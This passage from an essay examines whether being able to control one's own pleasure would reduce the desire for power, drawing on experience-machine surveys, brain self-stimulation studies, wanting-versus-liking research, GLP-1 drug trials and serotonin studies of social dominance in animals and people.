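A thought experiment by Robert Nozick can separate Holstein's possible motives. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a device that stimulates the brain to give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank. They choose their experiences in advance and, once inside, believe that everything is really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to spend our lives there. He argued that people care about actually doing things, not only about how doing them feels. He thought they also care what kind of person they are, and that someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly.

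In the experience machine, someone who wants to rule would see ministers obey him and crowds cheer. In reality, he would control nobody, and his life would depend on whoever maintained the tank. He would have everything he wanted if he was after the thrill of power, but none of it if he wanted to control what other people do. He would never be disappointed, because he would forget entering the machine, but he has to decide whether to enter while he still knows that the experience is simulated.

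Nozick also imagined a result machine, which produces in the world any result that a person would have produced. If Holstein cared only about foreign policy, he should refuse the experience machine and accept the result machine, which would achieve his aims without blackmail. But he would refuse both if he wanted to direct policy himself. Ambitious people often say that they want office for what they could do with it. Asking them whether they would use the result machine would test that claim, and some might be surprised by their own answers.

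In 1989 Nozick gave another example, of a man who believes that his critics admire him and his wife is faithful, when in fact the critics snicker at him and his wife is having an affair. He takes pleasure in these things because he thinks they are true, and he wants them to be true. The official takes the same kind of pleasure in her colleagues' respect.

### What people choose

Survey evidence supports Nozick's guess about his original question. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked first-year marketing and philosophy students that question, and 66 of 79, or 84%, preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats such results as a convincing counterexample to psychological hedonism, since most people chose the option with less pleasure. But about a third of those who refused didn't accept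 the terms of the question. For example, some worried that the machine might not work, which would also worry a hedonist.

Hedonists can also reply that the thought of entering the experience machine is unpleasant now, and that people refuse in order to avoid that feeling. Someone with hedonic control could test this by switching off her distress at the idea and then deciding whether to enter. If she still refused, the distress would not be her reason.

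Another objection is that people refuse Nozick's machine because they are attached to the lives they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked groups of 24 students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they know, whether or not it is real, and that refusing Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value reality.

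With groups this small, the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. Leaving the machine might also have meant losing everyone they knew. Even if De Brigard is right, his explanation gives little support to the claim about power. A minister who refuses a more pleasant life because he is attached to his current one is still refusing pleasure, and he stays in office. The explanation would, however, change the prediction for people who grow up with hedonic control. They would be used to living with the switch, and their attachment to that life would discourage them from taking up politics.

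Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% of 77 students thought the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer for themselves. According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), removing distractions from the story added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain some of the refusals, but probably not most.

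Boris would also have been much happier in the machine, so people who value reality could still have recommended it to him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 online participants to choose between them. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Both results make sense if most people care about reality but many of them care about pleasure more. An ambitious person who cares more about pleasure, but also about reality, might refuse an illusion of power that was only as pleasant as real power and accept one that was far more pleasant.

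The machine differs importantly from hedonic control because it replaces a person's whole world, not just their feelings. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested something closer to hedonic control, a pill that gives pleasurable experiences without cutting people off from their surroundings. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. But someone who takes the pill can still go to work the next morning and run for office, so the more acceptable device does less to force a choice between feeling powerful and being powerful.

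*Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) found that whether people say someone is "doing well" or has a "good life" depends far more on that person's psychological state than on external conditions. But judging how well a life is going is different from choosing what to pursue. A minister might agree that his brother the gardener has the better life and still not resign. Several of the machine surveys have the same limitation, since Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris, not what participants would do themselves. None of these surveys asked about ruling, and the students and online workers who took them may include few people who want power as much as Napoleon did.

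Weijers's 2018 results suggest that the desire for real power could weaken if other people entered machines. Of 140 American online participants, 42% thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. In another group of 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68% did. People valued reality less once the others had left it. This should apply especially to anyone who wants to rule, because there would be little point in governing people who were all in machines.

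## What happened when people and animals could stimulate their own reward circuits?

Since the 1950s, researchers have given laboratory animals, and a small number of patients, a switch that sends current into the brain's reward circuits. Unlike surveys about experience machines, which rely on an imagined device, these experiments show what some animals and people gave up for direct stimulation and whether it left them content.

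### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University in Montreal published the discovery of electrical self-stimulation in 1954. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had received a pulse of current to its brain. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked hard and persistently to do so. They never established where the tip of this rat's electrode was, although X-rays suggested that it was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain. In the experiments they published, rats pressed a lever for the current and soon stopped when Olds and Milner turned it off.

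Later experiments tested what rats would endure or give up for brain stimulation. Olds put an electrified grid between rats and the lever, and some crossed it despite shocks stronger than those that kept hungry rats from food. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. That hour was their only chance to eat, but some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of it on stimulation that they starved. A 1979 review, *Brain stimulation and reward*, reports that animals sometimes stimulate themselves to the point of exhaustion.

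Rats ignored food to press a lever that stimulated their reward circuits, and if the bridge official reacted to her switch in the same way, she would hardly bother with a promotion. This is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because the rats did not act as if they were satisfied. *Dopamine and Beyond*, which compares this research with work on depression, describes a rat working for stimulation as the opposite of a depressed patient, full of energy and eager for the next burst. A recent burst makes the rat work harder, unlike a meal, which makes an animal less hungry. A rat that crosses an electrified floor to reach the lever is also still pursuing a resource, the lever itself. An agent with the switch inside its head would have less reason to pursue resources, provided nobody could take the switch away.

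### Patients with a button

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in the brains of patients, who, unlike rats, could describe what the stimulation felt like. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two of them. One had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep suddenly, and he pressed the buttons that stimulated his brain partly to stay awake. He also said that one button gave him a pleasant sexual feeling. The other patient had epilepsy and could choose among many sites in his brain. The site he stimulated most often made him feel that he was about to remember something. He found other sites more pleasant, but he kept pressing the button for this one to try to recover the memory, and was frustrated that it never came. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than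 pleasure.

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a young gay man. In 1972 Heath and his colleague Charles Moan used brain stimulation in a now notorious attempt to make him attracted to women. B-19 pressed his button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the experimenters disconnected him. They described him as euphoric, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since pointed out that the published account is less clear than it seems about whether he felt pleasure. B-19 reported sexual arousal and a wish to press again, but the stimulation never brought him to orgasm, and Heath and Moan did not quote him saying that the current itself felt good.

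*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) gives the fullest account of how self-stimulation can affect someone's life. It describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She soon noticed that it also gave her erotic sensations. According to the passages that Gizmodo quotes, she enjoyed these most when she ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum strength and added short bursts at full strength. She became strongly aroused but did not reach orgasm. She kept using the device even though it gave her attacks of rapid heartbeat.

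Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes an account of a woman with a brain implant who, at her worst, stimulated herself all day. She neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to make it stronger. Over two years she also developed anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

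This woman had swapped one pursuit for another that she could not satisfy, although a supporter of the claim could correctly say that she was not going to seek high office. Her other symptoms also make it hard to regard her as content. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and after a short break she would demand it back. Like Frankfurt's addict, she needed a way to remove the desire itself, which the stimulator could not do.

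In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a calmer case. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward circuit. His doctors raised the stimulator's voltage step by step and asked him how he felt. At the highest settings, he was so happy that it was almost too much. They chose a lower setting, and he later asked for a slightly higher one so that he would feel happier in the following weeks, but his doctor refused.

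This man wanted a better ordinary mood, not the maximum, so his request was closer to raising the hedonic set-point than to wireheading. It suggests that not everyone with access to strong stimulation would become like Portenoy's patient, although his doctor held the controls and he never had the chance to press a button all day. We don't know how the higher setting would have affected his ambitions. All these patients were seriously ill before they received their electrodes, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a healthy person would do.

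### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, which self-stimulation depends on heavily, produced the pleasure of rewards. Berridge thought so too until his own experiments with rats changed his mind. He and the psychologist Terry Robinson describe those experiments in a review of their theory, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

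Berridge used facial expressions to measure how much a rat enjoyed something, independently of how hard it worked to get it. Human babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. If dopamine produced the pleasure of sweetness, a rat without dopamine should lick its lips less when sugar solution reached its tongue.

Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, so the lip-licking was more than a fixed reflex. A drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine increased their lip-licking, which showed that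 they enjoyed the sugar more, but they would still have starved with sugar in front of them.

When experimenters instead stimulated the dopamine system of normal rats, the rats pursued and ate more food, but their faces showed no sign that they liked it any better. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes similar results from other laboratories, where rats with raised dopamine levels ran more eagerly towards sweet food and worked harder for it.

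Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine mediates "wanting", including the pull of anything that signals a reward, and that "liking" depends on other processes. Berridge (2018) explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the quotation marks distinguish these basic processes from conscious feelings, which may or may not accompany them. "Wanting" also differs from a considered desire, which involves beliefs and plans, such as the official's belief that she would make a good head of department and her plan to become one. Normally "wanting" makes such desires more urgent, but an addict can sincerely plan to quit and still "want" the drug.

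Research on people supports the separation between wanting and liking. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and patients who had become apathetic about rewards still gave normal ratings to the taste of chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a tiny dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to feel, and the users said both buttons were worthless. They also insisted they were pressing the two equally often, when they were pressing the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine they could not distinguish from a placebo.

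The effect extends beyond drug users. In an experiment that Berridge summarises, people saw pictures of happy, angry or neutral faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty participants who had seen happy faces poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered to pay more for it than those who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the reverse effect. Neither happy nor angry faces changed how participants rated their mood.

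According to Robinson and Berridge, addiction develops when repeated drug use makes a vulnerable person's "wanting" system more reactive, often for years. The person then feels a stronger urge to take the drug, even if they enjoy it no more than before, or less. Most people who try a drug do not react this way. Even with heroin, only 25–40% of those who try it become addicted.

Some other theories of addiction would suit the claim better. The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues argue that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If they are right, an addict with hedonic control could switch off the distress and lose the main reason for taking the drug. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse when they are not distressed, sometimes months after withdrawal has ended, and mention reports that even a promotion or a lottery win can make relapse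 more likely in some people. Their reply seems convincing for those cases, but both theories may be right about different addicts, and relief from distress would still help many of them.

Edmund Rolls, who studies emotion and the brain, doubts that wanting and liking are as separate as Berridge thinks. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that it would have been wasteful for evolution to specify goals twice, once to make animals pursue them and once to make animals enjoy them, and his theory uses the same goal to explain both. This is plausible for healthy animals in ordinary conditions, which mostly enjoy what they pursue. It may not hold for Berridge's rats, or for an agent that directly changes one part of its own brain, because neither is in ordinary conditions.

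### Did the electrodes produce pleasure?

The separation of "wanting" from enjoyment suggests another explanation of the electrode experiments. If the current mostly acted on "wanting", each burst would have made the rat want the next one, whether or not it enjoyed either. That would explain why recent stimulation made rats more eager, and why Portenoy's patient kept turning up a device that was making her miserable. It would also fit B-19's wish to press again.

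Pleasure probably played a part too. Portenoy's patient enjoyed the sensations at first, one of Heath's patients said pressing his button felt good, and the man whose doctors adjusted his stimulator described great happiness. The electrodes were in different places and affected many nerve cells at once, so they may have produced pleasure in one patient, craving in another and both in a third.

If many of the electrodes produced craving rather than pleasure, they were a poor test of the claim, which is about agents who can give themselves pleasure. The results from the rats and Portenoy's patient therefore can't show that such agents would be content, or that they would all become compulsive button-pressers, as critics of wireheading sometimes assume.

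The distinction casts more doubt on the premise that agents drop a difficult means to a feeling once they have an easier one. More pleasure need not weaken a drive, because on Berridge's account how much an official wants the top job does not depend on how much she would enjoy it or how good she already feels. Robinson and Berridge note that cues and settings strongly affect such urges. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, but start to as landing approaches and they will soon be able to smoke. An ambitious official might similarly feel content for years, then crave promotion when a vacancy appears. However, nobody has shown that the desire for rank works like a craving for cigarettes, and some of it may come from deliberate planning, which needs no cue.

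To lose the desire for power, status or resources, a person would need to reduce "wanting" itself, which would not necessarily increase pleasure and could weaken other drives too. Berridge's dopamine-depleted rats would never have fought over territory, but they would not have walked across the cage for a meal either. An official in that condition would not take bribes, but would not do the job either. Supporters of the claim need a way to weaken one drive without affecting the others.

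### Drugs that weaken a craving

The nearest thing to that today may be the weight-loss drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Millions of people take them, and the best known is semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. *Experts have found an unexpected way weight-loss drugs change your brain* (Manek, 2026) describes experiments on mice with the human version of the GLP-1 receptor. The drugs reduced activity in the animals' reward system, and the mice ate less fatty food but as much of their standard diet as before. Switching off the reward circuit with lasers also reduced their appetite for fatty food. When the researchers removed the receptors from that circuit, the drugs had much less effect on how much fatty food the mice ate. Unlike Berridge's rats, these mice kept eating and lost only some of their appetite for fatty food.

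Three recent randomised trials tested semaglutide on people with alcohol use disorder, who have trouble controlling their drinking. The largest, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026), gave 108 patients who also had obesity a weekly injection of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks and offered all of them therapy. At the start, the patients drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. Adjusted for drinking at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

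The patients on semaglutide did not become much happier. Their psychological health improved slightly more than that of the placebo group, but their overall quality of life did not. An earlier trial, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025), tested low doses against a placebo for nine weeks in 48 people who were not seeking treatment. Semaglutide reduced their weekly craving and the amount they drank on drinking days, but not the number of drinking days. It had no significant effect on their depression scores. These results fit the idea that a drug can weaken a craving without adding pleasure.

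The third trial, in which Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave 50 adults semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks, had mixed results. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports that after six weeks the participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes, and those on semaglutide craved it about as much as those on placebo. In daily life, however, the semaglutide group reported fewer cravings and drank less on the days when they drank. *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (Kelley, 2026) reports that they also used cannabis on fewer days. The cravings people report over a week may therefore differ from those they feel when they hold and smell a drink.

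Even the link between reward circuits and behaviour is inconsistent. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* describes an older trial of exenatide, a related drug, which weakened the brain's response to pictures and other reminders of alcohol but did not significantly reduce heavy drinking in the group as a whole. It reduced heavy drinking only among patients with obesity. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that semaglutide may also reduce drinking by making people nauseous or full, and 57% of Klausen's semaglutide group reported nausea. Singh and Das compare the drugs to a brake on heavy drinking, since no trial has shown that they produce lasting abstinence or that the benefit continues after treatment stops.

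*'We have no freaking clue' what weight-loss drugs are doing* (Bennett, 2026) reports that some users feel flat or joyless as their cravings weaken. There is no sign in the trials that this is the usual result. But it is a risk for anyone who hopes to eliminate greed and keep everything else, because a drug that acts on reward in general may also dull the enjoyment of hobbies and friendships.

### Does anyone become less ambitious?

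If semaglutide can reduce craving for alcohol, it might also reduce the desire for promotion. Neither Klausen nor Hendershot measured ambition, competition or status-seeking, and no published study of these drugs seems to have done so. Researchers haven't even published results with them on gambling disorder, according to *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of gambling disorder*, although the desire to win money looks easier to study than the desire for promotion.

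The closest research measured employment, mental health and marital status, not the pursuit of power or status. Robert Kaestner and Cuiping Schiman found little evidence that GLP-1 drugs changed these outcomes in adults with diabetes, according to the University of Chicago's *GLP-1 drugs may hold few benefits beyond physical health, study finds*. If the drugs had destroyed people's general drive, one might expect some of them to leave work. But someone can lose all interest in becoming the boss and keep the same job, so employment figures would miss that change.

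Researchers at Rutgers University compared current and former users of GLP-1 drugs in survey data. According to Cara (2026), in *Scientists Find Intriguing Link Between Ozempic and Violent Behavior*, impulsive people were more prone to violence than others, but this link was weaker among current users. The lead researcher called the study "a first step, not a final answer", and people who stay on a drug may differ from those who stop. Even if the drugs restrain impulsive violence, they may not affect the calculated coercion that a rival uses to get the official's post.

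The effect on motivation may also vary from person to person. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* mentions an experiment in which liraglutide, another drug of this class, restored the motivating effect of hunger in people whose bodies responded poorly to insulin. Testing the drugs' effect on ambition directly would not be hard. Dozens of trials are under way, and researchers could ask participants, before and after treatment, to choose between a fixed payment and a contest that only one of them can win.

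## Does feeling better make individuals compete less for rank, or more?

Researchers have altered the brain chemistry of monkeys, mice and people and watched how they then competed with others or asserted themselves. The results bear on an objection that David Pearce raises to his own plan for abolishing suffering in *Superhappiness*, an essay on his BLTC Research website. Low mood and submissive behaviour may hold social hierarchies together, so if nobody felt low or anxious any more, everyone might compete for the top and society might become impossible to govern. Animals that accept a low rank do avoid fights by giving up space and food to stronger ones, according to the Open University's *Social competition, stress and subordination in animals*.

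In BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce welcomes much the same effect. He expects happier people to refuse to be bossed around, which makes raising everyone's mood "subversive of authority". In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, by contrast, the rulers use a pleasure drug to keep their subjects docile. The claim about hedonic control predicts that happy people will lose interest in rank, whereas Pearce predicts that they will stop tolerating a low one. But people who refuse to take orders may not want to give them, so a world without submission could have either more contests for power or fewer powerful people.

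Pearce answers his own objection by suggesting that people could enhance empathy along with mood, for instance with safe, long-lasting drugs related to MDMA (ecstasy). Still, he admits the objection is "much more serious than it sounds". Raising mood without planning for empathy too might make people hypercompetitive, and he thinks men competing for dominance with nuclear and biological weapons may be the gravest threat to life on Earth. He adds that nobody has systematically modelled what would happen to hierarchies.

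If pleasure can substitute for rank, as the claim assumes, individuals should compete less when they feel better. They should compete more if feeling better gives them energy and confidence to compete. Neither prediction may hold in general, because several brain systems affect how good an individual feels, and changing one may affect competition differently from changing another.

### A vacancy among the monkeys

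Many antidepressants act on serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. In *Serotonergic mechanisms promote dominance acquisition in adult male vervet monkeys*, Raleigh and colleagues (1991) studied 12 groups of monkeys, each with three adult males, at least three adult females and their young. They removed the dominant male from each group and randomly chose one of the two remaining males for treatment. Six of the chosen males received fluoxetine (Prozac) or tryptophan, both of which raise serotonin activity. The other six received a drug that reduces serotonin function. Later the researchers returned the dominant males, removed them again and gave each treated male the opposite treatment.

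The treated male became dominant in all 12 groups when drugs raised his serotonin activity, and his rival became dominant in all 12 when drugs lowered it. If the drugs had made no difference and each male had an even chance, the treated males would have become dominant in all 12 groups on the serotonin-raising drugs about once in 4,000 repetitions of the experiment.

A drug that many people take to feel better helped monkeys rise in rank, which is some evidence against the idea that a better mood would end the pursuit of rank. But the researchers measured rank, not happiness, and the drugs may have worked in some way other than by improving mood. Moskowitz, Pinard and colleagues (2001) note in *The Effect of Tryptophan on Social Interaction in Everyday Life* that raising serotonin function also makes monkeys friendlier. Treated males often win support within the group before they challenge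 a rival. Friendliness helped them reach the top, so the extra empathy that Pearce proposes might change how people compete without making them stop.

Low serotonin can make animals aggressive rather than meek. *Serotonin drives aggression and social behaviors* reports that mice without normal serotonin production in the brain were abnormally aggressive, and that their behaviour changed how the group's hierarchy developed. Raleigh and colleagues also distinguished dominance from aggression.

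The top position was also empty when their experiment began. The old leader regained it in every group when he came back, but he came back at the start of a period without treatment, so we don't know whether a male still on fluoxetine could have held him off. According to *The Biochemistry of Status and the Function of Mood States*, a change in rank also changes a vervet's serotonin level.

### Assertive people

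Moskowitz and colleagues looked for similar effects in 98 people, who took a gram of tryptophan three times a day for 12 days and a placebo for another 12. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was being taken. The participants recorded how they behaved in important social interactions throughout the day. Dominant behaviour in such records includes expressing an opinion or assigning someone a task. People behaved more dominantly on tryptophan, whichever treatment came first and whatever their sex. They also quarrelled less on it, but only if they had taken the placebo first.

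Their mood did not change, so feeling better probably did not make them more assertive. People can also become more assertive without becoming more ambitious. The bridge official might speak up more in meetings without wanting to run the department.

Unusually quarrelsome people reacted differently. When 39 of them took tryptophan and a placebo for 15 days each, they quarrelled less on tryptophan, and the men also behaved less dominantly. The women's dominance did not change significantly. Participants who took tryptophan second felt better on it, but the fall in men's dominance remained after the researchers adjusted for mood. Across the thousands of encounters they recorded, participants behaved slightly less dominantly when they felt better. This fits the idea that pleasure replaces rank, although people may simply enjoy conversations more when nobody needs to take charge.

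In *Tryptophan and interpersonal spin*, Zuroff, aan het Rot and Young found that tryptophan made irritable people's behaviour vary less from one encounter to the next. They were testing whether serotonin increases control over social behaviour. Better control could help a timid person speak up and a hot-tempered one back down, which might explain why tryptophan had opposite effects on dominance.

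The antidepressant citalopram also had mixed effects. In *Serotonergic intervention affects both social dominance and affiliative behaviour*, Tse and Bond (2002) gave ten healthy volunteers citalopram for two weeks and a placebo for another two. On citalopram, the volunteers were rated as less submissive by their flatmates and made more dominant eye contact with a stranger. But in a game with the stranger, they awarded themselves fewer points and sent more cooperative messages. Ten people are too few to settle much, and *The role of serotonin in human mood and social interaction*, a review of the tryptophan research, describes the evidence on dominance as preliminary. Still, these volunteers became both less submissive and more considerate, which is the combination Pearce hopes for.

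### Does misery keep losers down?

Pearce's objection assumes that low mood helps keep low-ranking animals in their place. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, tested a version of this idea on mice. They ranked mice in groups of four with the tube test, in which two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out. Then they blocked the tube behind the lower-ranking mouse so the top mouse had to lose. After ten such defeats a day for four days, the top mice had fallen to third or fourth place.

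These mice also lost more often to mice from other cages and spent less time on a warm spot on an ice-cold floor. They showed behaviour that researchers treat as roughly equivalent to depression, such as a weaker preference for sugar water and less struggling when they had to swim. Two weeks later, they still struggled less than other mice.

In settled groups, a mouse's rank did not predict whether it behaved as if depressed. Top-ranked mice became depressed after losing to mice they were used to beating, but not after repeated losses that they had learned to expect against stronger mice from other cages. If human hierarchies work in the same way, many people at the bottom of a stable one are not miserable about it, and making them happier might do little to make them compete for rank.

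Fan and colleagues then gave some of the deposed leaders ketamine, an anaesthetic that quickly relieves depression. Their depression-like behaviour eased within an hour. By the next day they were pushing more, retreating less, and had regained part of their lost rank. But ketamine did not raise the rank of any mouse that had been stably at the bottom. A similar treatment for people might revive ambition in those who have recently lost status without raising the rank of those who have long held low positions.

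Reducing low mood did not protect a mouse's rank. Researchers used light to silence the lateral habenula, a brain region that becomes active after disappointments, in high-ranking mice while they were losing contests. These mice showed less depression-like behaviour but still fell in rank. Activating the same region made high-ranking mice retreat and lose, so the brain activity behind low mood can make a mouse give way.

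The deposed mice also recovered when the researchers helped them win. Stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex during contests returned most of them to their former rank and reduced their depression-like behaviour. The same stimulation in the home cage, with no contest to win, did neither. *Astrocyte-derived dominance winning reverses chronic stress-induced depressive behaviors* reports a similar result in stressed mice after stimulating astrocytes, a type of support cell, in the prefrontal cortex. Those mice improved only if they won. But neither experiment tried to directly give mice the pleasure of winning, so they don't show whether that pleasure would have worked as a substitute.

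### Rank and the appeal of cocaine

If pleasure can replace rank, low-ranking animals might want drugs more. In *Social dominance in monkeys*, Morgan and colleagues (2002) scanned the brains of 20 macaques when they lived alone and when they lived in groups, to measure D2 receptors, a type of molecule through which dopamine acts on brain cells. The monkeys did not differ while they lived alone. In groups, the amount or availability of these receptors rose in the monkeys that became dominant and stayed the same in the subordinates. Subordinates would work for cocaine, but dominant monkeys would not keep working for it. Science News' *Biology of rank* reports that the low-ranking males readily gave themselves large amounts of the drug.

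Scans taken while the monkeys lived alone did not predict which of them would become dominant. The review *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* therefore interprets the receptor difference as a result of the hierarchy, not its cause. *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?* reports that D2-type receptor measurements also correlate with social status in people, but a correlation can't show which comes first.

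The macaque results offer some support for the claim. If high rank makes cocaine less attractive, the two may partly satisfy the same need, and a supply of cocaine might make rank less attractive. However, Morgan and colleagues studied how rank affected drug-taking, not whether drug-taking made monkeys stop competing. Czoty, Gage and Nader (2010) also note, in *Differences in D2 dopamine receptor availability and reaction to novelty*, that the effects of rank on receptors and on cocaine's appeal fade after long-term use. In *Social dominance in rats*, the dominant animals took more cocaine than the subordinates, the opposite of the pattern in monkeys.

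A study of mice helps explain why dopamine has no simple effect on competition for rank. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Study Uncovers Neural Mechanisms Underlying Social Status Link to Addiction* (2025), low-ranking males had a stronger dopamine pathway to the nucleus accumbens, which promotes reward-seeking, and a weaker one to the prefrontal cortex, which helps restrain it. Reducing dopamine-related proteins in the nucleus accumbens made low-ranking males seek methamphetamine less. Stimulating the pathway to the prefrontal cortex also reduced drug-seeking, and it made mice win more contests. Letting low-ranking males experience winning raised their rank and reduced their later drug-seeking. Among females, drug-seeking did not differ by rank.

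### Ambition and mania

Mania, a state of unusually high energy and elated or irritable mood that occurs in bipolar disorder, may be the best natural example of a good mood that makes people more competitive. People in hypomania, a milder form, can become grandiose and confront authority that gets in their way, according to *Compassion Focused Group Therapy*. It also describes research in which people vulnerable to bipolar disorder set themselves especially high goals for fame, wealth and political influence. Pearce acknowledges that antidepressants can trigger mania in susceptible people and that mania destroys critical judgement, so raising mood carelessly, which he warns against, is dangerous for at least some people.

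It is less clear whether the elation causes the ambition. GoodTherapy's *Goal setting may predict bipolar manic episodes* describes a study of 92 people with bipolar I disorder, the form that involves full manic episodes. They had higher ambitions for popular fame than a comparison group. Those with higher ambitions for fame and financial success also had a greater increase in manic symptoms over the next three months, so the ambition preceded the increase in symptoms. *Dominance Motivation, Goal Pursuit and Mania in Bipolar Disorder*, a doctoral thesis, found no support for a link between progress towards power and manic symptoms, although people did feel more powerful when they made progress.

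Success normally makes people ease off. In *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*, Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010) asked 12 people with bipolar disorder and 12 people without a mood disorder to choose three goals, such as working on a project for two hours a day. No one with bipolar disorder was in a manic or depressive episode when the study began. Three times a day for 21 days, everyone rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected next on a scale from 0 to 4.

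Overall, effort then fell by about 0.34 points for each point by which progress exceeded expectations, and rose by about 0.25 for each point by which it fell short. People with bipolar disorder reacted to disappointing progress much as the others did, but they eased off significantly less after doing better than expected. Some of the easing off may be a statistical artefact, because people tend to make more progress than expected when they have worked unusually hard, and an unusually hard morning is often followed by an easier afternoon.

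Fulford and colleagues explain easing off with a theory in which feeling good signals that a goal is going better than expected and needs less attention. If that is right, the official might ease off after giving herself the feeling of being well ahead for promotion. This is the best psychological argument here for the idea that pleasure replaces rank. But under this theory, she would then have more effort to spare for her other goals, which might include a seat on the city council. And if she were among the people who don't ease off after success, the feeling might not slow her down at all.

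Mania involves much more than pleasure, including a highly reactive reward system, great confidence and poor judgement. It shows that some elevated moods go with grand ambitions, but it gives little reason to expect such ambitions in someone who is merely content. In addition, the goals in Fulford's study were everyday projects rather than contests for rank.

### If everyone felt better

Judging by the evidence as a whole, the effect on competition probably depends on which brain system changes, and in whom. Neither of the simpler rules explains both the monkeys that rose in rank on Prozac and the quarrelsome men who became less dominant on tryptophan. Pearce draws a similar distinction between kinds of happiness. He thinks lifelong serenity, like the Buddhist ideal of extinguishing desire, might make a civilisation stagnate, whereas well-being based on dopamine would encourage curiosity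 and exploration. Because wanting is separate from liking, a change that intensifies wanting seems more likely to intensify competition than one that only adds enjoyment. None of these experiments added enjoyment alone, so they don't show what the purest form of hedonic control would do.

These studies also treated some individuals but not their rivals. In each vervet group, one of two males was going to become dominant, and the drug affected which one. If both had received it, still only one could have become dominant. They might have settled the contest sooner because they were friendlier, or fought longer because neither would give way. Pearce's objection is about a world in which everyone's mood has risen, and an advantage over an untreated rival is poor evidence about that world.

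Results from animals differ between species, so they apply only loosely to people. Drugs that raise serotonin make lobsters and crayfish more aggressive, while fluoxetine makes small finches called waxbills less aggressive and less active. Most of the experiments on rank also used males. Perhaps the safest lesson is that a drug can improve people's mood without making them passive. How they use their new confidence will depend on their options. An official who no longer fears her boss can resign instead of competing, but a captive vervet that no longer gives way still has to deal with the other males in its enclosure.

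## Do people want rank itself, or what rank brings?

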